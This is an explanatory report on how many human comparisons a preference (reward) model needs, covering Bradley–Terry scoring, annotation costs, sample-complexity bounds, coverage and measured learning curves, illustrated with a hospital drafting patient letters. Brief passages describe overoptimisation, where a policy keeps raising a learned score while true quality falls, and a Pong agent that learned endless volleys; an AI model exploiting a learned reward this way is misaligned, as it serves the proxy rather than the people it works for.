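# Learning a full human preference model from a small feedback dataset, and telling when the dataset is too small

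## What a preference model is and what a full one must do

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. The outputs may be summaries, images, robot movements or a chatbot's answers. Developers fit the model to comparisons, each recording a person's judgement that one output is better than another. They then train or steer an AI system towards outputs the model predicts people will like. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than they can define or produce it. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, a core reason the data work so well is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

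Suppose a hospital team uses a language model to draft letters to patients after clinic visits. Such drafts can be hard to read. In one study, described in the systematic review *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, two AI tools wrote up four scripted dermatology consultations. Most of their letters needed a reading age of 18 or over, while six of the eight human-authored letters were readable at 15 or younger. To get better drafts, the team shows its clinicians pairs written from the same notes, asks which they would rather send, and collects 500 comparisons. It fits a preference model to 400 of them and holds out the other 100 to test the model's predictions. Whether 500 is enough depends on what the team wants the model for.

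### From comparisons to scores

Each comparison consists of a prompt x (here, the clinic notes), the output the clinician preferred, and the one the clinician rejected. The usual preference model is a reward model, which gives each output y a single score r(x, y) and predicts that the clinician will prefer the output with the higher score. The reward model r is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

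Scores alone do not say how confident a prediction is. For that, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of preferring one output a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Suppose letter A scores 2.3 and letter B scores 1.3. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a clinician will choose A 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

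Fitting means adjusting the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the model. The logistic loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the output that won. If the clinician picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the clinician picks B, it is 1.31. A model that gives both letters equal probability has a loss of 0.69 either way, and one that scores the losing letter 3 points higher has a loss of about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The hospital team minimises the average loss over its 400 fitting comparisons.

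The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every letter's score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win and the absolute level is arbitrary. Winning a comparison also shows only that a letter was judged better than the other one. As Lambert points out, all the outputs being compared may be wrong. For example, a clinician comparing two drafts that both misstate a dose will still prefer one.

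The formula makes assumptions about people, some of which are false. Giving each output one score rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The formula also implies that mistakes vanish as the gap between scores grows, though a tired clinician can click the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%. A more serious problem, which Lambert raises in *Lecture 8*, is that one number combines tone, accuracy, length and the annotator's own habits, and that preferences shift with framing and over time. Stanford's textbook on machine learning from human preferences adds that the model fails when it pools people with different tastes. If surgeons want short letters and paediatricians want warm ones, scores fitted to both groups may not describe either.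 Developers still use Bradley–Terry because it is simple and a small dataset will rarely support a richer model.

### Why not ask people directly

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. A person could in principle supply every reward, but Christiano and colleagues called that "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they used a separate reward model. People judge a small sample of behaviour, and the model learns from those judgements and scores everything else.

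Their system ran three processes at once. A policy, the system being trained, acted in a simulated world and learned from the predicted rewards. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The system kept refitting the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, though with only one human-labelled run for each. The authors also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Results on Atari games were weaker, and even 5,500 human comparisons did not get the agent past the first level of Qbert. Overall, the authors estimated that their method reduced human interaction by a factor of about a thousand.

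Separating the two steps has other advantages. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that developers can fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own before anything depends on it. Testing first is very useful for a team with 500 comparisons. The policy can also keep learning from episodes that no person has labelled.

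### Putting the scores to work

For a language model, the policy is a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over outputs. The reference policy, π₀, is that rule before preference training. Training then looks for a policy π that maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of ln(π/π₀) over outputs that the trained policy produces. If each of these outputs is twice as probable as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

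*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the output's learned score and β sets how strongly the policy is held to the reference. When β is 1, scoring one point more than another output raises an output's relative probability by a factor of 2.7. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so small errors in the scores can change the probabilities a lot. If β is lowered far enough, true quality falls while the learned score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

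Best-of-N skips the training. The system draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Beirami and colleagues proved that its KL divergence is at most ln N − (N−1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For 16 drafts that comes to 1.8 nats. The chosen draft beats a fresh draft from the reference policy at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 94% for 16. That is by the reward model's own scores, and the clinicians may see it differently. (Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.)

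### Three jobs of rising difficulty

The easiest task for a preference model is choosing from a fixed list. Suppose the hospital had three letter templates and wanted to adopt one. Three templates make three pairs, so 500 comparisons spread evenly would give about 167 judgements for each pair. The team could count votes instead of training a neural network, and it wouldn't need to know how the two losing templates rank against each other.

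Improving a policy near its reference requires more of the preference model, because training produces letters that nobody has compared. It helps that these letters resemble ones the drafter already writes. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this resemblance as coverage, which is how well the compared pairs span the kinds of output the model will later have to judge. If the compared letters came from π₀, they cover a policy π when the ratio π/π₀ never exceeds some constant C. With C at 20, a kind of letter that made up 1% of the compared drafts can make up at most 20% of the new policy's output, so the model's errors on that kind of letter can matter at most twenty times as much.

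Song and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. This is a weaker requirement, but they note that C must still be reasonably small, and the KL limit alone doesn't ensure that, because a policy with a small average divergence can still make a few rare outputs far more likely. Christiano's team had already seen a policy go wrong after it moved away from its data. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

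Scoring any output at all is the hardest of the three jobs and the only one that needs a full preference model, meaning one that is accurate on any pair in its domain, including options nobody has compared. The matching condition in Song and colleagues is global coverage, which requires the same bound, C, to hold for every possible policy. One such policy always writes the letter that is least likely under the reference policy, so C must be at least the number of possible letters. For letters of 200 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is roughly 10 to the power 940. No dataset can cover that many letters by sampling them, so a full model has to learn what makes a letter good and apply it to letters unlike any it was fitted on.

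Existing reward models do this poorly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Random guessing gets 50%, so the change removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 leading reward models could rank responses to suit users who want different things from the same task. The best model picked the right response from a set 49.27% of the time. The benchmark tests differing tastes more than strange outputs, but a full model whose domain includes more than one reader has to handle both.

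A preference model's success at one job is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers saved several training checkpoints of a reward model that writes out its verdicts, then used each checkpoint to train a policy on 40,000 prompts. The checkpoint most accurate on a fixed test did not necessarily train the best policy. Lambert attributes this kind of mismatch to the way reward models are fitted, because developers fit them to classify pairs correctly and the loss doesn't include the quality of the resulting policy. The hospital's 100 held-out comparisons have the same limit. The current drafter wrote every letter in them, so they give some evidence of how well the model judges that drafter's letters and very little of how well it judges anyone else's.

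Whether a dataset is too small therefore depends on what the preference model will be used for. The same 500 comparisons could be ample for picking a template, borderline for slightly adjusting the drafter, and far too few for a model that must judge any patient letter.

### What a comparison costs

The obvious remedy for a small dataset is to collect more comparisons, which is cheap for some tasks. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and he and his colleagues priced 5,000 comparisons at about $36, less than a cent each. Comparing text costs more. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a crowdworker's comparison costs $1.30, based on the labour bill of a 2022 project, while a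 pair both written and judged by language models costs one or two cents.

The price of a comparison rises quickly with the length of the answers and the expertise of the person judging them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers about a source document. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI systems, advertises average pay of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, one such comparison costs about $10. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that an expert needed an average of 109 minutes to review a full professional work product. They value that time at $86, which matches Mercor's hourly rate only by coincidence, and they think the true market cost is higher. Those experts still agreed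 with one another only 71% of the time. Buying through a data vendor also means buying at a minimum scale, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one.

The hospital's feedback is relatively expensive. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) draws on a study in which clinicians took about ten minutes to evaluate one AI-written summary of a patient's records using a nine-item form. A language model did the same evaluation in 22 seconds for about five cents. Comparing two short letters without a form might be faster, or slower if the clinician checks both against the notes. At ten minutes each, 500 comparisons would take 83 hours, worth about $7,200 at Mercor's rate, and 5,000 would take 833 hours, nearly half of one clinician's working year.

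When a model must learn one person's preferences, that person has to make the comparisons. If the team wanted letters written the way one particular consultant likes them, 500 comparisons at 419 seconds each would take 58 hours of that consultant's time. Hiring more annotators would not shorten this, because their comparisons would record their own tastes.

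## How many comparisons a full model needs in theory

Before paying for more comparisons, the hospital team will want to know how many would be enough. Theory can show that 400 comparisons cannot achieve some of what the team might hope for, and how fast the number needed grows as the model has more to learn, but it cannot provide a number to budget for.

### Counting the information in an answer

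A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information, and Q comparisons can distinguish at most 2^Q rankings. Twenty letters can be ranked in 20! ways, so finding the exact ranking takes at least log₂(20!) ≈ 61.1 comparisons, which rounds up to 62. This limit applies to every learning algorithm, because with fewer comparisons at least two different rankings would produce the same answers.

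Real answers are sometimes wrong. If a clinician picks the better letter 75% of the time, each answer carries at most 1 − H(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of an error that occurs with probability p. The minimum number of comparisons for a ranking that is almost certainly right then rises to about 324. Professional judgement may be somewhat better. The GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time, as would be expected if each independently picked the better output 82% of the time. At that accuracy, the minimum is about 186.

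A constant error rate is a simplification, because under the Bradley–Terry model people err more often when two letters are close in quality. An answer about letters one point apart carries up to 0.16 bits, compared with about 0.002 for letters a tenth of a point apart. Most of the comparisons needed for a complete ranking are therefore between near ties, where a mistake does the least harm.

These floors also assume that someone chooses each pair based on the earlier answers. Drawing pairs at random is much less efficient. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), seeing every pair among K outputs takes on the order of K² log K random draws, while a well-chosen sequence can rank them in about K log K comparisons. Twenty letters make 190 pairs, and it takes about 1,107 random draws on average to draw every pair at least once. An exact ranking doesn't need all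 190, but it does need the 19 pairs of immediate neighbours, since no chain of other comparisons can show which of two neighbours is better. Collecting those 19 at random still takes about 674 draws on average.

Ranking 20 letters is a far smaller task than judging any letter the hospital might send. Each of the team's 400 fitting comparisons concerns a different pair of drafts. A model with an unrelated score for every draft would only record those 400 results and have no basis for predicting the 401st. To predict new results, the model needs some assumption that connects one pair to another.

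Giving each output a single score is already an assumption of this kind. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) works through a toy case with 20 letters, in which people's preferences do follow scores. An unrestricted model has to learn 190 separate probabilities, one for each pair, using only the answers about that pair. A reward model pools each letter's comparisons with all 19 others. If the probability of winning is linear in the score gap, this averaging reaches the same precision with a tenth of the comparisons.

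### Linear preferences and arbitrary ones

The team can't use separate scores for 20 letters to predict the score of a 21st. To do that, it needs a score that depends on attributes the letters share. The simplest choice is a linear utility, where the team describes each letter by d attributes, such as reading age, length and whether it names the next appointment, and assumes that the letter's value is a weighted sum of them. The team then only has to learn d weights.

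Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that learning the weights takes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, where ε is the largest error allowed in the value of any option. Their proof is another counting argument:

1. They pick a set of weight vectors so far apart that no single estimate could be within ε of two of them. At least c(1/ε)^(d−1) such vectors exist, where c does not depend on ε.
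2. They allow three answers to each question: the first option, the second, or no preference. Q questions can then produce at most 3 to the power Q different sequences of answers.
3. If there are fewer sequences than weight vectors, two people with different preferences would answer every question identically. Whatever weights the algorithm returns, they will be wrong for one of them.

The constant c shrinks quickly as attributes are added, so putting d and ε into the formula does not give a usable total. The formula does show how the minimum number of questions grows with precision: once ε is small, each halving of ε adds (d−1) log₃ 2 questions, which is about 6 for ten attributes and about 2,600 for 4,096. Zilberstein and colleagues cite a method that comes close to this minimum, needing on the order of d log(d/ε) questions. Their own study of heart-transplant priorities, with six attributes,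 took roughly 40 questions per person.

All of this assumes that people never answer wrongly, that each question can depend on the previous answers, and that the questions can describe any mixture of attributes, including options that don't exist. The hospital has noisy answers about a fixed set of pairs, and the drafts contain only the mixtures the drafter happened to write. Each of these differences makes the task harder. The result also assumes that value is exactly linear in attributes somebody has already listed.

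Suppose the team drops linearity and assumes only that utilities are monotone, meaning that more of a good attribute never makes a letter worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons can then grow exponentially with d. For example, if a letter has room for exactly half of 20 desirable features, there are 184,756 ways to fill it. None of them contains another, so learning that a surgeon accepts one combination doesn't reveal whether the surgeon accepts any other. If a paediatrician also has an arbitrary list of acceptable combinations, finding a letter that both accept means finding a common entry in two arbitrary lists. This is a classic problem in computer science, and in the worst case it takes communication proportional to the number of possible entries.

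This theorem applies only to two people with yes-or-no utilities, and to finding an exact maximiser of the sum of their utilities with probability at least 2/3. A person's taste in letters is unlikely to be an arbitrary list of 184,756 verdicts, and a team that only wants a good letter can settle for less than the exact best. But learning a full preference model is harder than finding one best letter. Even for the surgeon alone, 184,756 independent verdicts contain 184,756 bits. Each answer gives at most log₂ 3 bits, so a complete model would need about 117,000 error-free comparisons.

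So 400 comparisons can produce a full model only under a strong assumption about what preferences are like, and more data won't correct a wrong assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed this with simulated preferences. When the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When the preferences didn't follow it, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6. They also proved that the fit then ends up at the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, as measured by KL divergence on the pairs compared.

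### How error falls with noisy answers

The result closest to the hospital's position comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They consider a fixed dataset of noisy comparisons whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A frozen language model turns each prompt and output into a list of d numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of these. Fitting by the usual logistic loss then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

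‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ* is the list of true weights, and θ̂ is the list that the fit produces.
- d is the number of weights, and n is the number of comparisons.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.
- γ is the smallest value that P(1 − P) can take, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of one output winning. If no two scores can be more than 3 points apart, γ is 0.045. If they can be 6 points apart, it is 0.0025.
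- C is a constant that does not depend on the dataset. Zhu and colleagues do not give its value.
- Σ is a matrix that records how the two outputs differed in each compared pair. It makes the left-hand side a root-mean-square error: the typical mistake in the predicted score gap, averaged over the pairs that people compared.

(The published lemma defines γ by LB, where L and B are the maximum lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The proof uses 2LB, which is the largest possible gap, and the values above follow the proof. The lemma also has an extra term under the square root, which vanishes if the compared pairs cover every direction.)

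With perfect data, the loss would be lowest at the true weights. Random mistakes in the answers tilt the loss by an amount of order √(d/n), which moves the lowest point. It moves less when the loss curves upwards more sharply. The curvature is at least γ, so dividing the tilt by γ gives the bound. A lopsided pair adds little curvature because everybody gives the same answer whether the true gap is 5 points or 6.

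With n = 400, √(d/n) is 3.2 for 4,096 free features and 0.16 for 10. A count of 4,096 is realistic, since Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open language model, represents text with that many features. Allowing a 5% chance of failure adds 3 to d, which raises the 0.16 to 0.18, while the value for 4,096 features still rounds to 3.2. To reduce √(d/n) to 0.16 with 4,096 features, the team would need about 164,000 comparisons, or around 16 years of a clinician's working time at ten minutes each.

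Noise also makes the error shrink more slowly as comparisons are added. With perfect answers and well-chosen questions, each halving of the error takes a fixed number of extra comparisons. Under Zhu and colleagues' bound, each halving requires four times as many comparisons in total, so the hospital would need 1,600 instead of 400 to halve the error, and 6,400 to halve it again. Better analysis will not remove the square root, because Zhu and colleagues prove that when n is large enough relative to d, no method can guarantee that the resulting policy's shortfall is of smaller order than √(d/n), even on data with reasonable coverage.

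### Why the bound gives ratios and no threshold

The formula doesn't show that 400 comparisons are enough for ten features, because the 0.16 still has to be multiplied by C/γ. With gaps capped at 3 points, 1/γ is 22, so 0.16 becomes 3.5 before multiplying by C.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a version with every constant written out. For linear scores it is

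(1/γ) √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / n)

With ten features, 400 comparisons, a 5% chance of failure and gaps of at most 3 points, this bound is 6.0 points. Two numbers between −3 and 3 can't differ by more than 6 anyway, so the guarantee adds no information. Lowering the bound to one point would take about 14,500 comparisons for ten features and about 2.1 million for 4,096.

The 14,500 figure isn't a reliable estimate of the real requirement either, because the formula covers the worst case, in which every pair is as uninformative as the most lopsided pair possible. Ratios are more trustworthy because the unknown constants cancel. If C, γ and the quality of coverage stay about the same, a model with 4,096 free features needs about 400 times as many comparisons as one with ten, and cutting the features to a quarter helps as much as quadrupling the data. A team that measures its error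 at 400 comparisons can use the square root in the formula to estimate its error at 1,600, but it can't use the formula to determine whether 400 was enough.

Even the ratio may be too pessimistic for large models, since the features rarely vary independently. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a surface of much lower dimension. Preferences may also depend on only a few features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the floor on the squared error falls from order d/n to order (k/n) log(d/k) if only k of the d features matter. With ten relevant features among 4,096, k log(d/k) is about 60. The team would need more comparisons than if it knew which ten mattered, but far fewer than it would need to learn 4,096 weights.

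### What the compared pairs leave out

Zhu and colleagues' bound limits the error only in directions that the data cover, which matters for a full model. If every draft opened with the patient's name, no comparison would show how much the name affects preferences, and the bound would not limit the error in the name's weight.

Large models always have this problem with small datasets. Each comparison gives evidence about one direction, the difference between the features of its two letters. Four hundred comparisons cover at most 400 of 4,096 directions and leave at least 3,696 without evidence. The model's predictions along those directions come from its starting point and the penalties in its training.

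A large n does not guarantee good coverage. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options, which translates easily into letters. Letter A contains jargon and a summary, B contains only jargon, C has neither and D has only a summary. Jargon is worth −1 and a summary is worth 0.1, so D is the best letter. The dataset compares A with B almost every time, and B with C once. Since A and B both contain jargon, comparing them gives information only about summaries. Everything the model can learn about jargon rests on the one comparison of B with C, and a clinician following the Bradley–Terry model will choose B 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight on jargon comes out positive, and the model recommends A or B, either of which is at least a full point worse than D. Further comparisons of A with B don't help. The expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however large n gets.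 (Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic policy, which marks down poorly covered options, avoids this trap.)

Some good letters may never appear among the drafts. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes worst-case proofs that a learner starting from π₀ needs a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage ratio between π₀ and the best policy. The proofs use a reference policy that hardly ever produces the best option. If the best kind of letter made up one draft in a thousand, the 800 drafts in 400 comparisons would have a 45% chance of including none of that kind.

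Pukdee and colleagues combine coverage with the size of the score gaps to bound accuracy, which is what a team can observe. Their bound relies on the fact that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the score gap is smaller than the true gap. If the root-mean-square error is half a point, at most a quarter of pairs can have an error of a point or more. If 80% of pairs are truly at least one point apart, the model must then rank at least 55% correctly, and it would usually do much better. They call the size of the true gaps the margin. A second quantity, connectivity, links errors on the compared pairs to errors on the outputs that matter. Connectivity is low if two candidate models could agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still disagree about the test outputs.

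These ideas were tested on real data with four models, each a linear score fitted to frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was trained on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and all four were tested on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
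| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Every row had the same number of comparisons and features, and therefore the same √(d/n), but accuracy still varied by eight points. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while the test covered general instructions. Connectivity helps to explain the differences but does not predict the full order, since PKU-SafeRLHF had by far the lowest connectivity and still slightly beat HH-RLHF. Four datasets are also too few to establish a pattern. For the hospital, 400 comparisons of cardiology letters and 400 spread across departments would give the same value in the formula, but models trained on them could perform quite differently on a dermatology letter.

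### Bounds for neural reward models

Most reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, so the linear results describe them only loosely. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for nonlinear scores, but it contains a term that does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows, so it can't guarantee that the error goes to zero.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, 2025) replace linearity with the weaker assumption that the true reward is smooth. They prove that the squared error of a suitably sized network falls at least as fast as N^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of comparisons, d is the dimension of the input and β measures the reward's smoothness, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. In a linear model with good coverage, doubling the comparisons halves the squared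 error. For the network with d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is 1/7, so halving the error can take 2⁷, or 128, times as many comparisons. With thousands of input dimensions, the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful unless the reward depends on far fewer.

Luo and colleagues measure the policy's regret, meaning the average value lost by choosing the option the model scores highest. Their guarantee improves when the best option usually beats the alternatives by a wide margin. In the example above, halving the guaranteed regret takes about 2.1 million times as many comparisons if nothing is assumed about how clear the preferences are. That factor falls toward 128 as the preferences become clear-cut. In simulations with 16,384 training comparisons, regret rose and became more variable as they made more of the pairs near toss-ups. Their theorem also assumes a finite list of options in which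 enough comparisons link every option to the rest. This would suit a hospital choosing among a few letter templates according to the patient's notes. A freshly written letter almost never recurs, so the theorem does not apply directly to free text.

Chen and colleagues' bound for nonlinear models does shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate. One version replaces the unknown true weights with the fitted ones, so a team could in principle compute it. The bound depends critically on α, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which measures how well the data cover the direction they cover least. For a neural network, Σ is built from how much each score gap changes when the network's parameters change slightly. The team would also need limits on how sharply the scores can curve, and for nonlinear models the theorem holds only beyond some unspecified number of comparisons.

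Coverage made a large difference in their one experiment, which used a simulated running robot and a reward network with 84 parameters. A model fitted to 100 comparisons predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α instead raised it to 96.4%.

The bound guarantees nothing when α is zero. Each comparison contributes one direction, so α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than trainable parameters. The bound is therefore no help to a hospital that fine-tunes a network with billions of parameters on 400 comparisons. Yet developers routinely train reward models with far more parameters than comparisons, and many of those models predict well on new pairs. Worst-case theory does not explain how much of that success comes from what the network learned in pretraining, so the hospital has to test how well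 a model trained on its 400 comparisons predicts new ones.

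## How measured accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

The hospital could not determine from theory whether 400 comparisons are enough, so this section looks at how accurate preference models were when other people fitted them to datasets of different sizes. Researchers usually fit the same model to larger and larger parts of one dataset and record the share of held-out comparisons it predicts correctly. They call the resulting graph a learning curve. The best-known curves with human judges start at 8,000 comparisons or more, and most of the evidence about smaller datasets comes from simulated judges.

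### The threshold at 2,000 comparisons

The best-known warning about small datasets comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of runs they wanted, so they replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model. It scored pairs of responses to a broad range of written instructions, and the higher-scoring response was always labelled as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these error-free comparisons.

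With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a loss barely better than guessing. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The same pattern appeared in the gold scores when the team used the reward models to choose outputs or for training.

One possible explanation is that a single pass over so few comparisons gives the network too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on the same data four times, and the gold scores did not change at all. A single pass over four times as much data raised them substantially, so the reward models needed more comparisons rather than more training on the same ones.

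In these experiments, larger models didn't need much less data than smaller ones to get past the threshold, even though they know more about language to begin with. According to a footnote in the paper, this contradicted some other internal findings and could be an artefact of the setup. The uncertainty matters here because the hospital would start from a far better language model than any that existed in 2022.

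The experiment also differs from the hospital's situation in two ways that affect how many comparisons are needed. The gold model's labels contained no errors, so the hospital would need more than 2,000 human comparisons to get the same information. But the experiment's prompts covered many kinds of instructions, and the hospital's narrower task of writing to patients after a clinic visit may take fewer comparisons to learn. The 2,000 figure comes from one setup, and there is no strong reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

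### About one point per doubling

Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had measured how accuracy grows with data from human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of the comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points. Each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. Their smallest dataset was four times Gao's threshold, so their curve can't show whether a threshold exists.

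When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human. The judgements were carefully collected. The hired judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to their own curves. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The formula for the accuracy of the resulting preference models is

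accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, and the choice matters. With natural logarithms, a doubling of the data adds 1.04 points. With base 10, it adds 0.45. Natural logarithms are the likelier reading, because the paper uses "log" for natural logarithms when it discusses KL divergence, and because 1.04 is close to what Stiennon's team found.

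For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the two readings give these accuracies:

| Comparisons | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| 8,000 | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| 500 | 63.9% | 68.5% |
| 1 | 54.6% | 64.4% |

A hospital team shouldn't rely on the formula's estimate of 64% accuracy from 500 comparisons. Bai and colleagues fitted the formula to their helpfulness data, which held about 96,000 comparisons, and centred it around 80,000, more than seven doublings above 500. The last row shows that the formula is a poor description of learning from scratch, since it predicts accuracy well above chance from a single comparison.

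Some of that head start may be real. The models were trained on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before they were trained on any of the crowdworkers' choices. A hospital that starts from a plain language model would not have this advantage. Each curve also came from a single training run, so the accuracy at 500 comparisons is that of a model at the very beginning of a long run. A model trained carefully on only 500 comparisons could do better or worse.

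The formula did not carry over to a second dataset of similar size. When Bai's team trained the same series of models on Stiennon's summary comparisons, they found a fairly sharp change in behaviour between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. The two groups' results also differ on how much a larger model helps compared with more data. In Stiennon's results, doubling the model raised accuracy about as much as tripling the data, whereas in Bai's formula the model has to grow more than fourfold to match one doubling of the data.

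Both groups found that doubling the data added about one point of accuracy. If the same slope held for the hospital, going from 400 comparisons to 6,400 would take four doublings and add about four points. At ten minutes each, the 6,000 extra comparisons would take 1,000 hours of clinicians' time and cost $86,000 at the rate used earlier. The slope could well be steeper for small datasets, as it was in Gao's curves just past their threshold, but neither of the human datasets can show that.

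Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored highly. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the models had fewer of them to learn from. If the hospital's drafter improves, the same preference model will probably be less accurate on the new drafts.

### When more comparisons do not help

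Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public preference datasets on equal terms. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of each dataset. They then tested the models on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks whether reward models prefer the better answer in chat, reasoning and safety tasks.

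More data improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, by amounts that varied with the dataset. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, had the largest average gain, 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model. The larger models gained less from each doubling on every dataset. Accuracy on HH-RLHF, which contains the comparisons Bai's team released, appeared to saturate early, reaching 95% of its final value with 10% to 25% of the data.

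That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds. If the full dataset gives 70% accuracy, 95% of that is 66.5%. Going from a tenth of the data to all of it takes 3.3 doublings and adds 3.5 points, which is again about one point per doubling. A tenth of HH-RLHF is also some 14,000 comparisons, 35 times what the hospital has.

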